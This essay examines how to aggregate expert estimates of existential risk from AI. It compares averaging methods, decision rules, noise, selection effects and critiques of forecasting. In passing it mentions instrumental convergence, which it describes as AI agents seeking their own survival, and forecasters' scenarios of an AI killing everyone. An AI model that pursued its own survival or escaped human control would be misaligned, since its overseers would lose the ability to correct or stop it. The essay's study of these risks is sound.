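Sevilla accepted part of Ord's argument. He kept the geometric mean of odds as his default for pooling people's considered views, but recommended the arithmetic mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. If exactly one of several models is right, the overall probability of catastrophe is the sum of each model's risk multiplied by the chance that the model is right. When the models are equally likely to be right, this sum is the arithmetic mean of their risks.

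Considered views can also differ because each person has different evidence. Suppose two forecasters both start at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and each finds independent evidence that divides the odds by ten. Both now report 1.1%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would be at 0.11%, which is lower than any average of the two reports. For this reason, some forecasters extremise a pooled estimate by raising its odds to a power greater than one. A power of 1.5 improved past forecasts on Metaculus, but its users have since become less underconfident, so the correction may no longer help. The same power would turn the invented panel's 0.6% into 0.05%.

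Disagreement about existential risk from AI seems to come more from conflicting models than from differences in evidence. If the XPT's participants had mainly lacked one another's evidence, months of debate should have brought them much closer together than it did. The panel members at 95% and 0.000001% presumably have incompatible ideas of what advanced AI will be like. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a risk of 0.04%, which makes sense under neither idea. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities is 47.5%. Neither of them believes that figure either, but it is the right probability for someone who thinks they are equally likely to be correct.

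A plain arithmetic mean gives each panel member's model a one-in-seven chance of being right merely because the panel has seven members, and few people would assign the chances that way. Adding an eighth person who agreed with the optimist would cut the mean from 16.3% to 14.3% without adding any reason to be optimistic. Ord's argument is a good reason not to let the optimist's number cancel the pessimist's, but it does not show how likely the pessimist is to be right.

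Sevilla also makes an exception for poorly calibrated outliers, people with extreme estimates whose stated probabilities don't match how often things happen. He recommends excluding them before taking the geometric mean of odds, or using the median if they can't be excluded, but he says he does not know how to detect them. Applying his default method to p(doom) therefore requires first settling whether the extreme estimates are noise.

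### How one essay got from 18.7% to 1.6%

These choices decided the result of *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay that a health economist entered in a 2022 contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation. The fund offered prizes to anyone who could substantially change its views on AI. It put the risk of catastrophe at about 15% if someone built human-level AI, and said that a figure as low as 3% would change its direction. The essay estimated this risk at 1.6%.

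In one survey, 42 people with an interest in AI risk estimated the probability of each of six steps toward catastrophe, such as aligned systems being much harder to build than misaligned ones. The steps came from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which catastrophe requires all six. Taking the geometric mean of odds for each step and multiplying the six resulting probabilities gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe.

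The author thought this hid how uncertain the respondents were as a group. He borrowed a method that Ord had developed with Anders Sandberg and Eric Drexler to estimate the chance that humanity is alone in the universe. For each of the six steps, a computer separately picked one respondent's answer at random, then multiplied the six answers. It did this 5,000 times. About half of the resulting risks were below 3%, and about one in twenty were at least 50%. The geometric mean of odds across all 5,000 was 1.6%.

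Low answers have a large effect in a chain like this because high ones cannot make up for them. Six steps at 60% each give a risk of 4.7%. Changing one step to 10% and another to 100% lowers the risk to 1.3%, because multiplying by 100% does not raise the product of the other five.

Critics objected to how the author averaged the simulated worlds in the last stage. The worlds were supposed to be rival possibilities, one of which is real, and Sevilla himself recommends the arithmetic mean in that situation. The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 results was 9.65%. One critic pointed out that 7.6% of the simulated worlds had a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone add at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall probability, so it cannot be 1.6%. This objection is decisive if the 1.6% is meant as a probability that someone could bet on.

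Another objection was that the method breaks up each person's view. If Aida puts every step at 10% and Bjorn puts every step at 99%, Aida's overall estimate is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%. Someone who thinks that one of them is right, but doesn't know which, should put the risk at 47%. Picking the probability of each step at random from their answers mostly produces cases where Aida is right about some steps and Bjorn about others, and two or three of Aida's answers are enough to make the risk very small.

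The author responded by multiplying together each real respondent's six answers and averaging the products. This makes it possible to separate the effects of the two objections.

| How the six answers were combined | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own answers | 2.3% | 17.3% |
| Answers mixed between respondents | 1.6% | 9.65% |

Mixing different people's answers cut the arithmetic mean by almost half, which suggests that people who were pessimistic about one step tended to be pessimistic about others. The choice of average had a much larger effect. When each person's answers are kept together, the arithmetic mean is more than seven times the geometric mean and close to the 18.7% that the essay was written to correct.

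The essay's starting figure also depended on the choice of average. Using the arithmetic mean for each of the six steps would have given a product of 9.74% instead of 18.7%. Many respondents had put individual steps close to 100%, and the geometric mean of odds gave those answers extra influence. Once the author multiplied the steps, the extreme values were near zero, so the same average lowered the final result.

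When a reader asked about outliers, the author dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, and the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%. He had removed the same number of answers from both ends, but the low ones had been pulling the mean down more than the high ones had been pulling it up. In the invented panel, dropping one estimate from each end also triples the geometric mean of odds, and it cuts the arithmetic mean by three-quarters. Trimming equally from both ends is fair to the people on the panel, but it can still change the average substantially.

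Before doing any calculation, the author had also changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, because their odds don't work in a geometric mean. He acknowledged that this made an answer of 99.9% count as more certain than an answer of 100%.

He accepted that reasonable people could prefer the arithmetic mean, but said the distribution mattered more to him than any average of it. His best illustration was a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. If that figure reflects uncertainty about whether a notoriously bad electrician did the wiring, the real risk may be either 50% or 1%. The owner should find out who did the wiring before buying expensive insurance, but would never think to check if they knew only the average. This is a good argument for publishing all the estimates or a range, but outliers cause a different problem for a range.

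### One estimate can set the end of a range

The panel's full range is 0.000001% to 95%. Dropping the highest and lowest estimates narrows it to between 0.1% and 10%. A single extreme estimate can set the end of a range however large the panel is. If 1,000 people put the risk at 3% and one puts it at 95%, the arithmetic mean is 3.1%, but the range still ends at 95%. Sevilla suggests reporting the 10th and 90th percentiles alongside the median, which avoids this by leaving out a tenth of the panel at each end.

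How much the ends of a range matter depends on how a decision-maker uses it. One well-known rule, maxmin expected utility, uses only the ends. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed it in 1989 for people who cannot settle on a single probability distribution. *Uncertainty and Decision in Climate Change Economics* (Heal and Millner, 2013) describes it alongside several other rules for deciding without agreed probabilities.

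Let A be the set of available actions and P the set of priors. An action a leads to the outcome a(s) if the world is in state s, and U is the utility of that outcome. For each action, the decision-maker calculates the expected utility under every prior p in P and notes the lowest. The rule is to choose the action whose lowest value is highest:

max over a in A of [ min over p in P of E_p U(a(s)) ]

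Suppose a catastrophe with probability p would reduce utility by 100 units, and a policy that reduces utility by 6 units would halve that probability. Doing nothing has an expected utility of −100p. Adopting the policy has an expected utility of −6 − 50p, because the 6-unit loss is certain and half the risk remains. The policy is better when 50p is greater than 6, so the break-even probability is 12%.

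| Probability of catastrophe | Do nothing | Adopt the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001% | −0.000001 | −6.0000005 |
| 10% | −10 | −11 |
| 12% | −12 | −12 |
| 95% | −95 | −53.5 |

Both options are worst when the risk is highest, so a decision-maker who follows the maxmin rule only needs to look at the top of the range. If the top is 95%, the worst case is −95 without the policy and −53.5 with it, so the decision-maker adopts the policy. If removing one person lowers the top to 10%, the worst case is −10 without the policy and −11 with it, so the decision-maker does nothing.

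The low estimate doesn't affect either decision. Replacing 0.000001% with zero, or with 9%, would leave every worst case in the comparison unchanged. Someone using this rule for this kind of policy would therefore make the same choice with or without the optimist on the panel.

The exact value of the high estimate doesn't matter either, as long as it is above the break-even point of 12%. If the pessimist's estimate were 13% instead of 95%, the decision-maker would still adopt the policy. Trimming reverses the decision only because nobody else on the panel is above 12%. In the latest AI Impacts survey, trimming would have to remove more than a quarter of the answers to reverse the decision under the maxmin rule.

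An expected-utility calculation using the panel's arithmetic mean gives the same two verdicts as the maxmin rule, because the mean is 16.3% with the extreme estimate and 3.2% without it, and the threshold is 12%. If the calculation uses the median or the geometric mean of odds, the policy fails with or without trimming. The arithmetic mean and the maxmin rule agree here only because the panel is small. In the group of 1,001 people, the arithmetic mean of 3.1% would count against the policy, but the maxmin rule would still favour it because of one estimate.

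Heal and Millner observe that the rule gives every prior in the set equal status and then bases the decision on the worst one, which they describe as extreme aversion to ambiguity. Unlike some other rules they discuss, it doesn't allow one prior to count as more plausible than another. The only judgment to make about an outlier is therefore whether to include it in the set.

They say that the set should contain every prior consistent with what is known. This is a better test than distance from the group, because an estimate can be far from all the others without conflicting with any evidence. The test works reasonably well for the climate. Heal and Millner compare twenty estimates of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Warming of less than 1°C is clearly very unlikely, but the estimates disagree a great deal about the chance of extreme warming, so the evidence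 does little to limit the end of the range that matters most to a cautious decision-maker. For AI, there are no past cases, so the evidence rules out even less, and the test, applied literally, might admit every estimate on the panel.

### A policy for which the low estimates matter

The low end of the range matters when a policy does the most harm in worlds where AI would have been safe. Suppose that a permanent ban on advanced AI would remove the risk of catastrophe from AI. The ban gives up nothing of value if AI would have been catastrophic, but if AI would have been safe, it leaves people exposed to pandemics and other dangers that AI could have averted, an expected loss of 60. If p is the probability that AI would have been catastrophic, the ban's expected utility is −60(1−p), which is lowest when p is lowest.

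With the full range, the ban's worst case is almost exactly −60. The earlier policy, which lowers utility by 6 and halves the risk, has a worst case of −53.5, so the decision-maker chooses it instead. The low estimates prevent the ban, because if the pessimist were the only person on the panel, the ban's expected utility would be −3 and the decision-maker would choose it by a wide margin.

Dropping the lowest estimate would still not change the result, because the range would then begin at 0.1% and the ban's worst case would improve only from −60 to −59.94. For the ban to win, the range would have to begin above about 10.8%, which would mean removing all six panel members whose estimates are below 95%.

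The low outlier has little influence because 0.000001% and 0.1% are less than a tenth of a percentage point apart. That gap would matter much only if the losses were thousands of times larger. The high outlier is 85 percentage points above the next-highest estimate. Under the maxmin rule, a policy can therefore depend heavily on whether the panel includes optimists, but rarely on whether the most extreme optimist is among them.

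## Why extreme estimates may be error or selection

A single high estimate can reverse a decision, so it matters whether that estimate is a mistake. People who want to drop extreme estimates usually give one of two reasons. One is that estimates of existential risk contain large errors, and the most extreme estimates probably contain the largest. The other is that people who think the risk is high are more likely to enter the field, answer surveys and attract journalists, so published estimates are higher than a representative group of informed people would give.

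### Regression to the mean

The argument from error runs as follows:

1. Estimates of existential risk contain large errors.
2. When many people make noisy estimates, those furthest from the middle tend to contain the most error.
3. Anyone who uses the estimates should therefore discount the extreme ones.

The second step relies on regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by less extreme ones when measurements are noisy. The student with the top mark in a large class was probably both able and lucky. She will be just as able on the next exam but probably less lucky, so her mark will probably fall. A person's p(doom) is likewise the estimate they would have reached without mistakes, plus any error from misreading the question, rounding, or faulty reasoning.

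Suppose a group's estimates centre on 3% and one member says 95%. In base-10 log-odds these are −1.51 and +1.28, which are 2.79 apart. If errors make up half of the variance in the group's estimates, the best guess at what this member would have said without errors is half as far from the centre, at −0.12, or 43%. The table gives the same correction for a very low estimate and for a noisier group. The correction assumes that error-free estimates and errors both follow bell curves in log-odds, and that everyone's errors are about the same size.

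| Stated estimate | Corrected, if half the variance is noise | Corrected, if nine-tenths is noise |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 43% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001% | 0.002% | 0.7% |

The correction depends heavily on how much of the spread is noise. One way to measure this is to ask people the same question twice, some months apart. The XPT came close to doing so, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change the forecasts of either the specialists or the superforecasters. Passing moods and careless mistakes therefore probably explain little of the spread. But asking again won't expose an error in reasoning that someone makes every time, because their answer will stay the same.

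### How much the question affects the answer

The most striking evidence that the errors are large comes from an experiment on question wording. Alongside the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the risk of human extinction by 2100. When the question asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was about 1 in 30 million. Another account gives 1 in 15 million, but either way the second wording lowered the median by a factor of around a million.

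The experiment varied both the number format and the examples, so it can't show which had the larger effect. One commenter attributed the effect to the use of odds, arguing that people meet odds in lotteries and percentages in election forecasts, so 1 in 1,000 feels like a higher risk than 0.1%, although they are equal. Another commenter expected the examples to matter more and proposed swapping them, so that one group would see rare events, such as death by lightning, as percentages, and the other would see common events, such as rolling a five, as odds.

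An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the wording had affected the tournament's forecasters less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The first commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. Suppose that asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold. The median estimate for extinction from AI would then be about 1 in 260,000 among superforecasters and 1 in 330,000 among experts, and the well-known gap between the two groups would disappear.

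The median estimate moved when the wording changed, which is evidence of error in ordinary estimates as well as extreme ones. It does not show which wording brought people closer to the truth. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely might write 1% on one form and 1 in 10 million on the other, and only the second answer would look like an outlier in log-odds.

Polls that all ask for percentages also disagree, though by much less. The median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2% in the XPT's public sample. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, reports that in its own earlier polling of Americans, the median for the same outcome and date was around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%.

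Another XPT result suggests that some of the variation has little to do with AI. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Someone who had noticed a danger specific to AI would have no reason to be unusually worried about nuclear war. The pattern could come from a habit of giving high or low numbers, or from a general belief about how hard it is to kill everyone. That belief might be well founded, but it isn't specific to AI.

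Noise can also distort an average. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, point out that errors are lopsided near the ends of the probability scale. If the evidence supports 99%, an error can raise an estimate by at most one percentage point but can lower it by many, which makes the mean too low but does not bias the median.

For a small risk, the same effect makes the mean too high. Suppose the evidence supports 1%. A third of respondents report that figure, a third overstate the odds tenfold and a third understate them tenfold. Their answers are 1%, 9.2% and 0.1%, with a median of 1% and a mean of 3.4%. The mean is a little over three times the median, as it was in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, even though everyone in the example has the same information. A mean far above the median is therefore not evidence that a worried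 minority has information that the others lack.

Baron and colleagues also think that forecasters move their answers toward 50% because they know they are missing information. For a rare event, that would raise nearly every estimate, and so the median too. A forecaster whose own evidence suggested 0.1% might report 1%. Baron and colleagues used data on international events, though, and someone who feels ignorant about extinction might instead move toward zero because it has never happened.

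### A simulation of the optimizer's curse

When someone ranks options by noisy estimates, the top option probably ranks first partly because it was overestimated. This is called the optimizer's curse. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overvalued the item, so careful bidders offer less than they think it is worth. In 2026 a blogger sceptical of existential risk used a simulation of the optimizer's curse to try to calculate how large these overestimates might be.

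Each run of the simulation starts with 100 imaginary threats to humanity. Their true probabilities come from a power law, a distribution in which small values are common and large ones become steadily rarer. The blogger chose a power law because many measures of danger, such as deaths in wars and the sizes of earthquakes, roughly follow one. The blogger set the minimum probability at one in 10 million. With these settings, each threat's probability has a 1 in 10 chance of being above one in a million and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being above 1%.

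An imaginary researcher then estimates the probability of each threat. To produce each estimate, the simulation multiplies the true probability by 10 raised to a random number from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of two. About 68% of the estimates therefore fall within a factor of 100 of the truth, and overestimates are as common as underestimates. The simulation caps estimates at 100%.

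Finally, the researcher ranks the threats and picks the one with the highest estimate. In one run, the top threat appeared to have a 6.64% chance of destroying humanity, but its true probability was 0.00002%. Over several thousand runs, the estimate for the top threat was too high by a median factor of about 60,000.

The blogger also varied the settings. The top threat's overestimate was about a thousandfold with 10 threats instead of 100, and about a millionfold with 1,000 threats. Each one-unit change in the standard deviation of the errors changed the overestimate by a factor of about 100. Even a researcher who underestimated threats a thousandfold on average still overestimated the top one about tenfold. The overestimate disappeared only when the blogger combined several favourable settings.

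In another version, half the threats were well understood, with a standard deviation of one, and half were speculative, with a standard deviation of two. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one, but was really a quarter as dangerous. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* puts existential risk from AI at 100 times that from nuclear war. The blogger argued that if Ord thought the AI estimate was much less certain, he could keep both estimates and still reasonably conclude that nuclear war was the greater danger.

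Much of the headline result follows from the assumptions. In base-10 logarithms, the variance of the true risks is about 0.19 and the variance of the errors is 4, so about 95% of the variation in the estimates is noise even before the researcher ranks them. The true risks are also tiny. In about 99 runs out of 100, none is above one in 1,000. The blogger points out that raising the smallest allowed probability generally leaves the overestimate unchanged, but this can hold only while the true risks remain very small, because nobody can overestimate a 1% risk by more than a factor of 100.

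The simulation is also limited in what it can show about outliers because it ranks threats, not experts. If AI became prominent because early researchers overestimated its risk, as the blogger suspects, everyone who later learned from them may have picked up their mistake. The median estimate would then also be too high, and dropping the most extreme experts would do little to correct it.

The same reasoning applies to experts. Suppose 100 of them estimate one risk whose true odds are 1 to 1,000, and their errors are as large as the simulation's. The highest estimate will typically overstate the odds by a factor of about 84,000, giving a probability of 98.8%, and the lowest will understate them by the same factor, giving about one in 84 million. Noise alone could therefore produce a spread nearly as wide as the XPT superforecasters'. But the lowest estimate in this example is as wrong as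 the highest, so the argument is no reason to drop 95% while keeping one in 84 million.

The assumed size of the errors is the weakest part of the case. The blogger based it on how widely people disagreed in surveys, chiefly the XPT. Disagreement measures error only if estimates are scattered randomly around the truth. If some dissenters know something others don't, part of the spread is information, but the simulation treats it as noise. Using the result to show that dissenters are noisy would therefore be circular. The spread could also understate the error, as the blogger acknowledges, because a mistake everyone shares doesn't make them disagree.

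### Who ends up on the list

Selection can distort a list of estimates even if everyone on it reasons well and answers honestly. People with high estimates may be more likely to work on the subject, to be invited to take part in surveys, to reply, and to be quoted by journalists.

Few people devote their careers to a danger they consider negligible. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a milder form of this selection affects AI researchers in general. Many of them entered the field because they believed AI could change the world, and a technology that powerful might well change it for the worse. They add that a high p(doom) has become a way of showing commitment within the AI safety community.

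Forecasting may attract people who already worry about existential risk, partly because forecasters overlap with effective altruism, a movement that has made such risks a priority. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 9% of the XPT's superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 42% of its experts. Selection is therefore a more obvious concern for the experts, who gave the higher estimates.

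Participation is another source of selection. In the XPT, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that academics willing to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers are probably unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that the world could end. The commenter proposed recruiting faculty and doctoral students from unrelated fields as a comparison group.

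Smaller surveys have similar problems. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, and about a tenth replied. Only about 10 of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship programme. Respondents rated the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. That gap is too wide for the small sample alone to explain.

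Sceptics often decline to give a number, so they don't appear in lists of estimates. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI methods, has called extinction "pretty unlikely" without giving a figure, although he thought the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe on the scale of Covid-19 was fairly high. People who compile lists can also exclude sceptics by requiring evidence of expertise that sceptics had no reason to acquire. In one online discussion, a participant reported mostly paying attention to people who had shown that they could reason seriously about weird futures, and knew of none who put the risk below 10%. Another participant replied that people who think the subject unimportant will have spent their time on something else. Someone who cared only about tax policy could dismiss almost everyone's views on existential risk in the same way.

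The selection effect is easier to see when different groups respond to the same statement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares three groups' agreement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the event at Harvard, 93% of the audience members in the study agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

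AI advanced between these surveys, which may explain some of the difference. But audience members who already knew the arguments well arrived with similar estimates to those who barely knew them, which suggests that people's reasons for attending affected their estimates more than prior reading did. The audience's median estimate rose from about 50% before the event to about 70% afterwards, so a survey taken only afterwards would have combined the effects of the talk and of selection.

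The next table gives median estimates for groups that entered their samples for different reasons. Rows 1, 2 and 4 cover extinction by 2100. Rows 3 and 5 also include permanent disempowerment and have no deadline.

| Group | How people came to be in it | Median |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Strong forecasting records | 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | Knew about AI and joined a tournament on existential risk | 3% |
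| AI Impacts respondents, 2023 | Published machine-learning research and replied to a survey | 5% |
| Existential security summit | Attended a meeting about existential risk | 25% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Chose to hear a talk on extinction from AI | about 50% |

The surveys asked different questions, which partly explains the ordering. The public doesn't fit the pattern neatly, since its median was 2% in one poll and around 15% in another. But the two groups that chose to attend an event about existential risk had medians several times the researchers' 5%.

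### How much selection alone could do

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. In it, 10,000 equally capable people each spend a month studying AI risk. Their final estimates follow a bell curve in log-odds, centred on 1%, with about two-thirds between 0.1% and 9%. Those with estimates of 10% or higher go to work in the field, and the rest return to their old jobs.

| | All 10,000 people | The 1,490 who enter the field |
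|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 1% | 22% |
| Share above 50% | 2.3% | 15% |
| Share above 95% | 0.05% | 0.36% |

The field's median estimate is 22 times that of the people it came from, even though nobody in the model exaggerates or changes their mind after entering. This effect doesn't require a strict threshold. If people with estimates below 10% entered at a tenth of the rate of those above it, the field's median would still be 14%.

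The five people whose estimates are above 95% were already in the original group, but selection made them about seven times as common in the field, so they look less unusual there than they should. Selection also removed the people at 1%, whose estimates were exactly typical of that group. Trimming can't undo this, because dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the field's estimates would leave the median at 22%.

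The model's figures resemble the summit's median of 25%, but a different centre, spread or threshold would give a different result, so the resemblance isn't evidence that selection caused the median. The model also assumes that people form their estimates before entering the field. If 1,490 people had entered for unrelated reasons, started near 1% and then found good arguments for 22%, a survey of the field could have the same median. Asking people for an estimate when they enter and again a few years later would help show whether they arrived with high estimates or formed them afterwards.

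### Selection in the other direction

Selection can lower estimates as well. People who believe advanced AI will probably kill everyone have a strong reason not to build it, so samples of machine-learning researchers may contain too few of them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* mentions this as a possible bias in the AI Impacts survey. Academics and officials may also understate their estimates in public to avoid sounding crazy.

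Field's results illustrate how hard it is to separate selection from learning. The survey asked about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents familiar with the idea, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with its premises.

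It is at least as plausible that people who were already worried read the literature as that the literature made them worried. The relationship is also fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence (the tendency of agents with different goals to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival) had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

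Another limit of the selection argument is that it applies only to averages. It gives a reader reason to distrust a field's median, but it doesn't identify a mistake in anyone's reasoning. Presumably some people became seismologists because they thought earthquakes were dangerous, and they were right. A reader who can evaluate a dissenter's argument should do that, and then it matters much less how the dissenter came to the subject. Selection matters more to a reader who can't, and who has to rely on how many experts hold each view.

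### Correcting an estimate or removing it

Both arguments support correcting estimates more directly than they support dropping them. In the invented panel of seven from the previous section, the arithmetic mean was 16.3% with the pessimist's 95% and 3.2% without it. If noise accounts for half of the variance, the correction moves each estimate halfway to the 3% median in log-odds, which gives a mean of 8.3%. The pessimist's estimate becomes 43%, which is above the 12% at which the example policy was worth its cost. A decision-maker using the maxmin rule would therefore adopt the policy if that estimate were corrected, but not if it were dropped.

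Selection calls for a different correction than error does. Someone compiling estimates could give less weight to groups that people joined because they were worried, or seek estimates from well-informed people who study something else. Either would change how much a high estimate counts without altering or discarding it.

If the 95% estimate were pure noise, it would make sense to drop it. But the argument from error assumes that everyone's estimate is noisy, and if noise explained all of the variation, the panel member at 3% would have no more insight than the one at 95%. The middle of the group would still be a good guide if the errors were as likely to be high as low, but the selection argument is a reason to doubt that they are. Taken far enough, the two arguments together count against using any of the estimates.

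### The case against using any of these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor reach roughly that conclusion. They think forecasts of existential risk are too unreliable for governments to use, though they don't object to them as an academic exercise. A state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% is a weak reason unless the forecaster can explain it.

People usually justify a risk estimate with past cases. An insurer, for example, can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. For extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence of whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

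A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and physics gives a rough idea of how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. AI has no comparable theory, because the unknowns are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it.

That leaves personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a forecaster's skill on other questions carries over to this one. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody should become much more worried about aliens. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the explanations that the XPT's forecasters wrote and found mostly speculation, such as that an AI would cool the planet to make computers run faster and kill everyone by accident,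 or that it would look for resources in space and leave Earth alone.

They also argue that a forecaster's record can't show whether they habitually overestimate rare events. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always reports the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. The true probabilities of the events are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The two forecasters would need to answer roughly 100 million questions under the logarithmic score, or roughly a trillion under the Brier score, for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

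These figures are so high partly because the forecasters answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred concerns an event with a probability below 1%. A test designed for the purpose could be much shorter. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the 1% was probably too high, because there would be only a 5% chance of that result if it were right. Such a test could identify forecasters who never go below 1%. Confirming an estimate of one in a million would still take millions of questions, and the test would not show whether skill on other subjects carries over to AI.

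Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules encourage high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens is infinite, so an uncertain forecaster has reason to choose a figure near the top of their range. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk could be anywhere from 0.0001% to 10%, with every order of magnitude equally likely. The middle of that range is about 0.03%, but its mean is about 0.9%, and the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the mean. This is less of a problem than they suggest, because 0.9% is the probability on which such a forecaster should bet, for the reason Ord gave in defence of the arithmetic mean.

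Their complaint about how people interpret the numbers is harder to answer. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than they would call optimistic. When an expert puts a number on a vague fear, an official who interprets that number also ends up with a vague feeling, which may differ from the expert's.

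They list many reasons why estimates might be too high and put the reasons why estimates might be too low in a footnote. They find the footnoted reasons less persuasive and also think the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict AI. That is a defensible principle for governments, but it concerns who has to justify a policy and can't show that the true risk is lower than people think.

In a related objection, one reader of their essay argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in the essay's claims that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. The estimates look even less useful given another reader's point that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk. For an asteroid, it can compare the outcome with and without a deflection mission, but it is unclear what "no safety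 effort" would mean for AI, because companies already work on controllability to satisfy customers who want products that do as they are told. Asking for estimates under specified policies, or under fast and slow progress as FRI has done, solves part of this problem.

In the podcast episode *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, FRI's research director, defends collecting these estimates, arguing that policy disagreements in such a complicated area are much harder to discuss without a reference set of probabilities. He compares the estimates to surveys of expected inflation, which economists have run since the 1960s. The comparison supports asking people the same question regularly, since changes in their answers may be informative even if the level is wrong. It is weaker support for the accuracy of the answers, because inflation forecasters,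 unlike forecasters of existential catastrophe, learn how wrong they were within a year or two.

The XPT's lack of convergence is also weaker evidence than Narayanan and Kapoor take it to be. They suspect that forecasters mostly kept their initial views because there was so little evidence to change anyone's mind. Several participants gave more practical explanations in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. They had debated in written threads with mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another had wanted to arrange calls to discuss assumptions. A better format might have changed more minds, although it could not have supplied the missing evidence.

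If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the estimates are guesses, that is no reason to trim the extremes, because a range from 0.1% to 10% would consist of guesses just as much as a range from zero to 99%. They advise governments to choose policies that are compatible with many possible levels of risk and helpful even if the risk is negligible. But this rules out any policy that wouldn't help if the lowest estimates were right, however high the real risk is. The example policy, which reduces utility by 6 units and is worth adopting if the risk is above 12%, would fail their test even if the real risk were 50%. The first reader asked them to also require that the policies help if the risk is high.

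## When a lone dissenter may see what others miss

The arguments from error and selection treat distance from the group as a reason for suspicion. But someone who had noticed a danger that everyone else had overlooked would be far from the group too. People who want to keep extreme estimates usually reason like this:

1. Information about a danger is unevenly spread, so a few people may know something important that most experts don't.
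2. Experts who share training and data also share blind spots, so their agreement doesn't rule out a mistake.
3. An informed minority would therefore look like outliers.
4. Trimming the outliers removes the estimates that could correct the shared mistake.

### How well the premises hold up

The first premise is clearly true of private facts. Employees of an AI company, for example, can watch how its unreleased systems behave. But the best-known dissenters don't rely on private facts. Yudkowsky has published his reasons, including at book length, and many people who disagree with him have read them. If he knows something they don't, they failed to grasp it even after reading his explanation. That happens, but they may instead have understood the argument and found a flaw in it. Ignorance becomes a less plausible explanation for the disagreement the longer the argument has been public.

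One version of the second premise concerns superforecasters. In an online dialogue, *Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justifed?*, one participant argues that good short-range forecasters will predictably underestimate rare disasters, because ignoring such events slightly improves a forecaster's record until one happens. Suppose an upheaval has a 1% chance each year, and one forecaster always says 1% while another always says 0%. There is a 95% chance that after five years nothing has happened and the one who says 0% has the better score.

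The other participant thought this was a reason to defer to superforecasters slightly less, but not to ignore them. Ignoring them would be justified only if the effect made experienced forecasters worse at long-range questions than people with no practice, which seemed implausible. The careless habit is also easier to catch when forecasters answer questions on many subjects. With 100 unrelated upheavals, each with a 1% chance per year, the chance that none happens in five years is below 1%.

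The two also disagreed about extrapolating trends. The first pointed out that extrapolating the power of chemical explosives would have ruled out nuclear weapons. The second recalled that AI Impacts had studied about 35 technologies and that extrapolation would have missed a sudden jump only in explosives. A method that fails once in about 35 cases is good enough for most purposes, but it can't rule out a 3% risk.

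Shared blind spots are therefore plausible, but they could hide reasons for optimism as easily as reasons for alarm. If the field inherited overestimates from its early researchers, the informed minority would be the people with low estimates.

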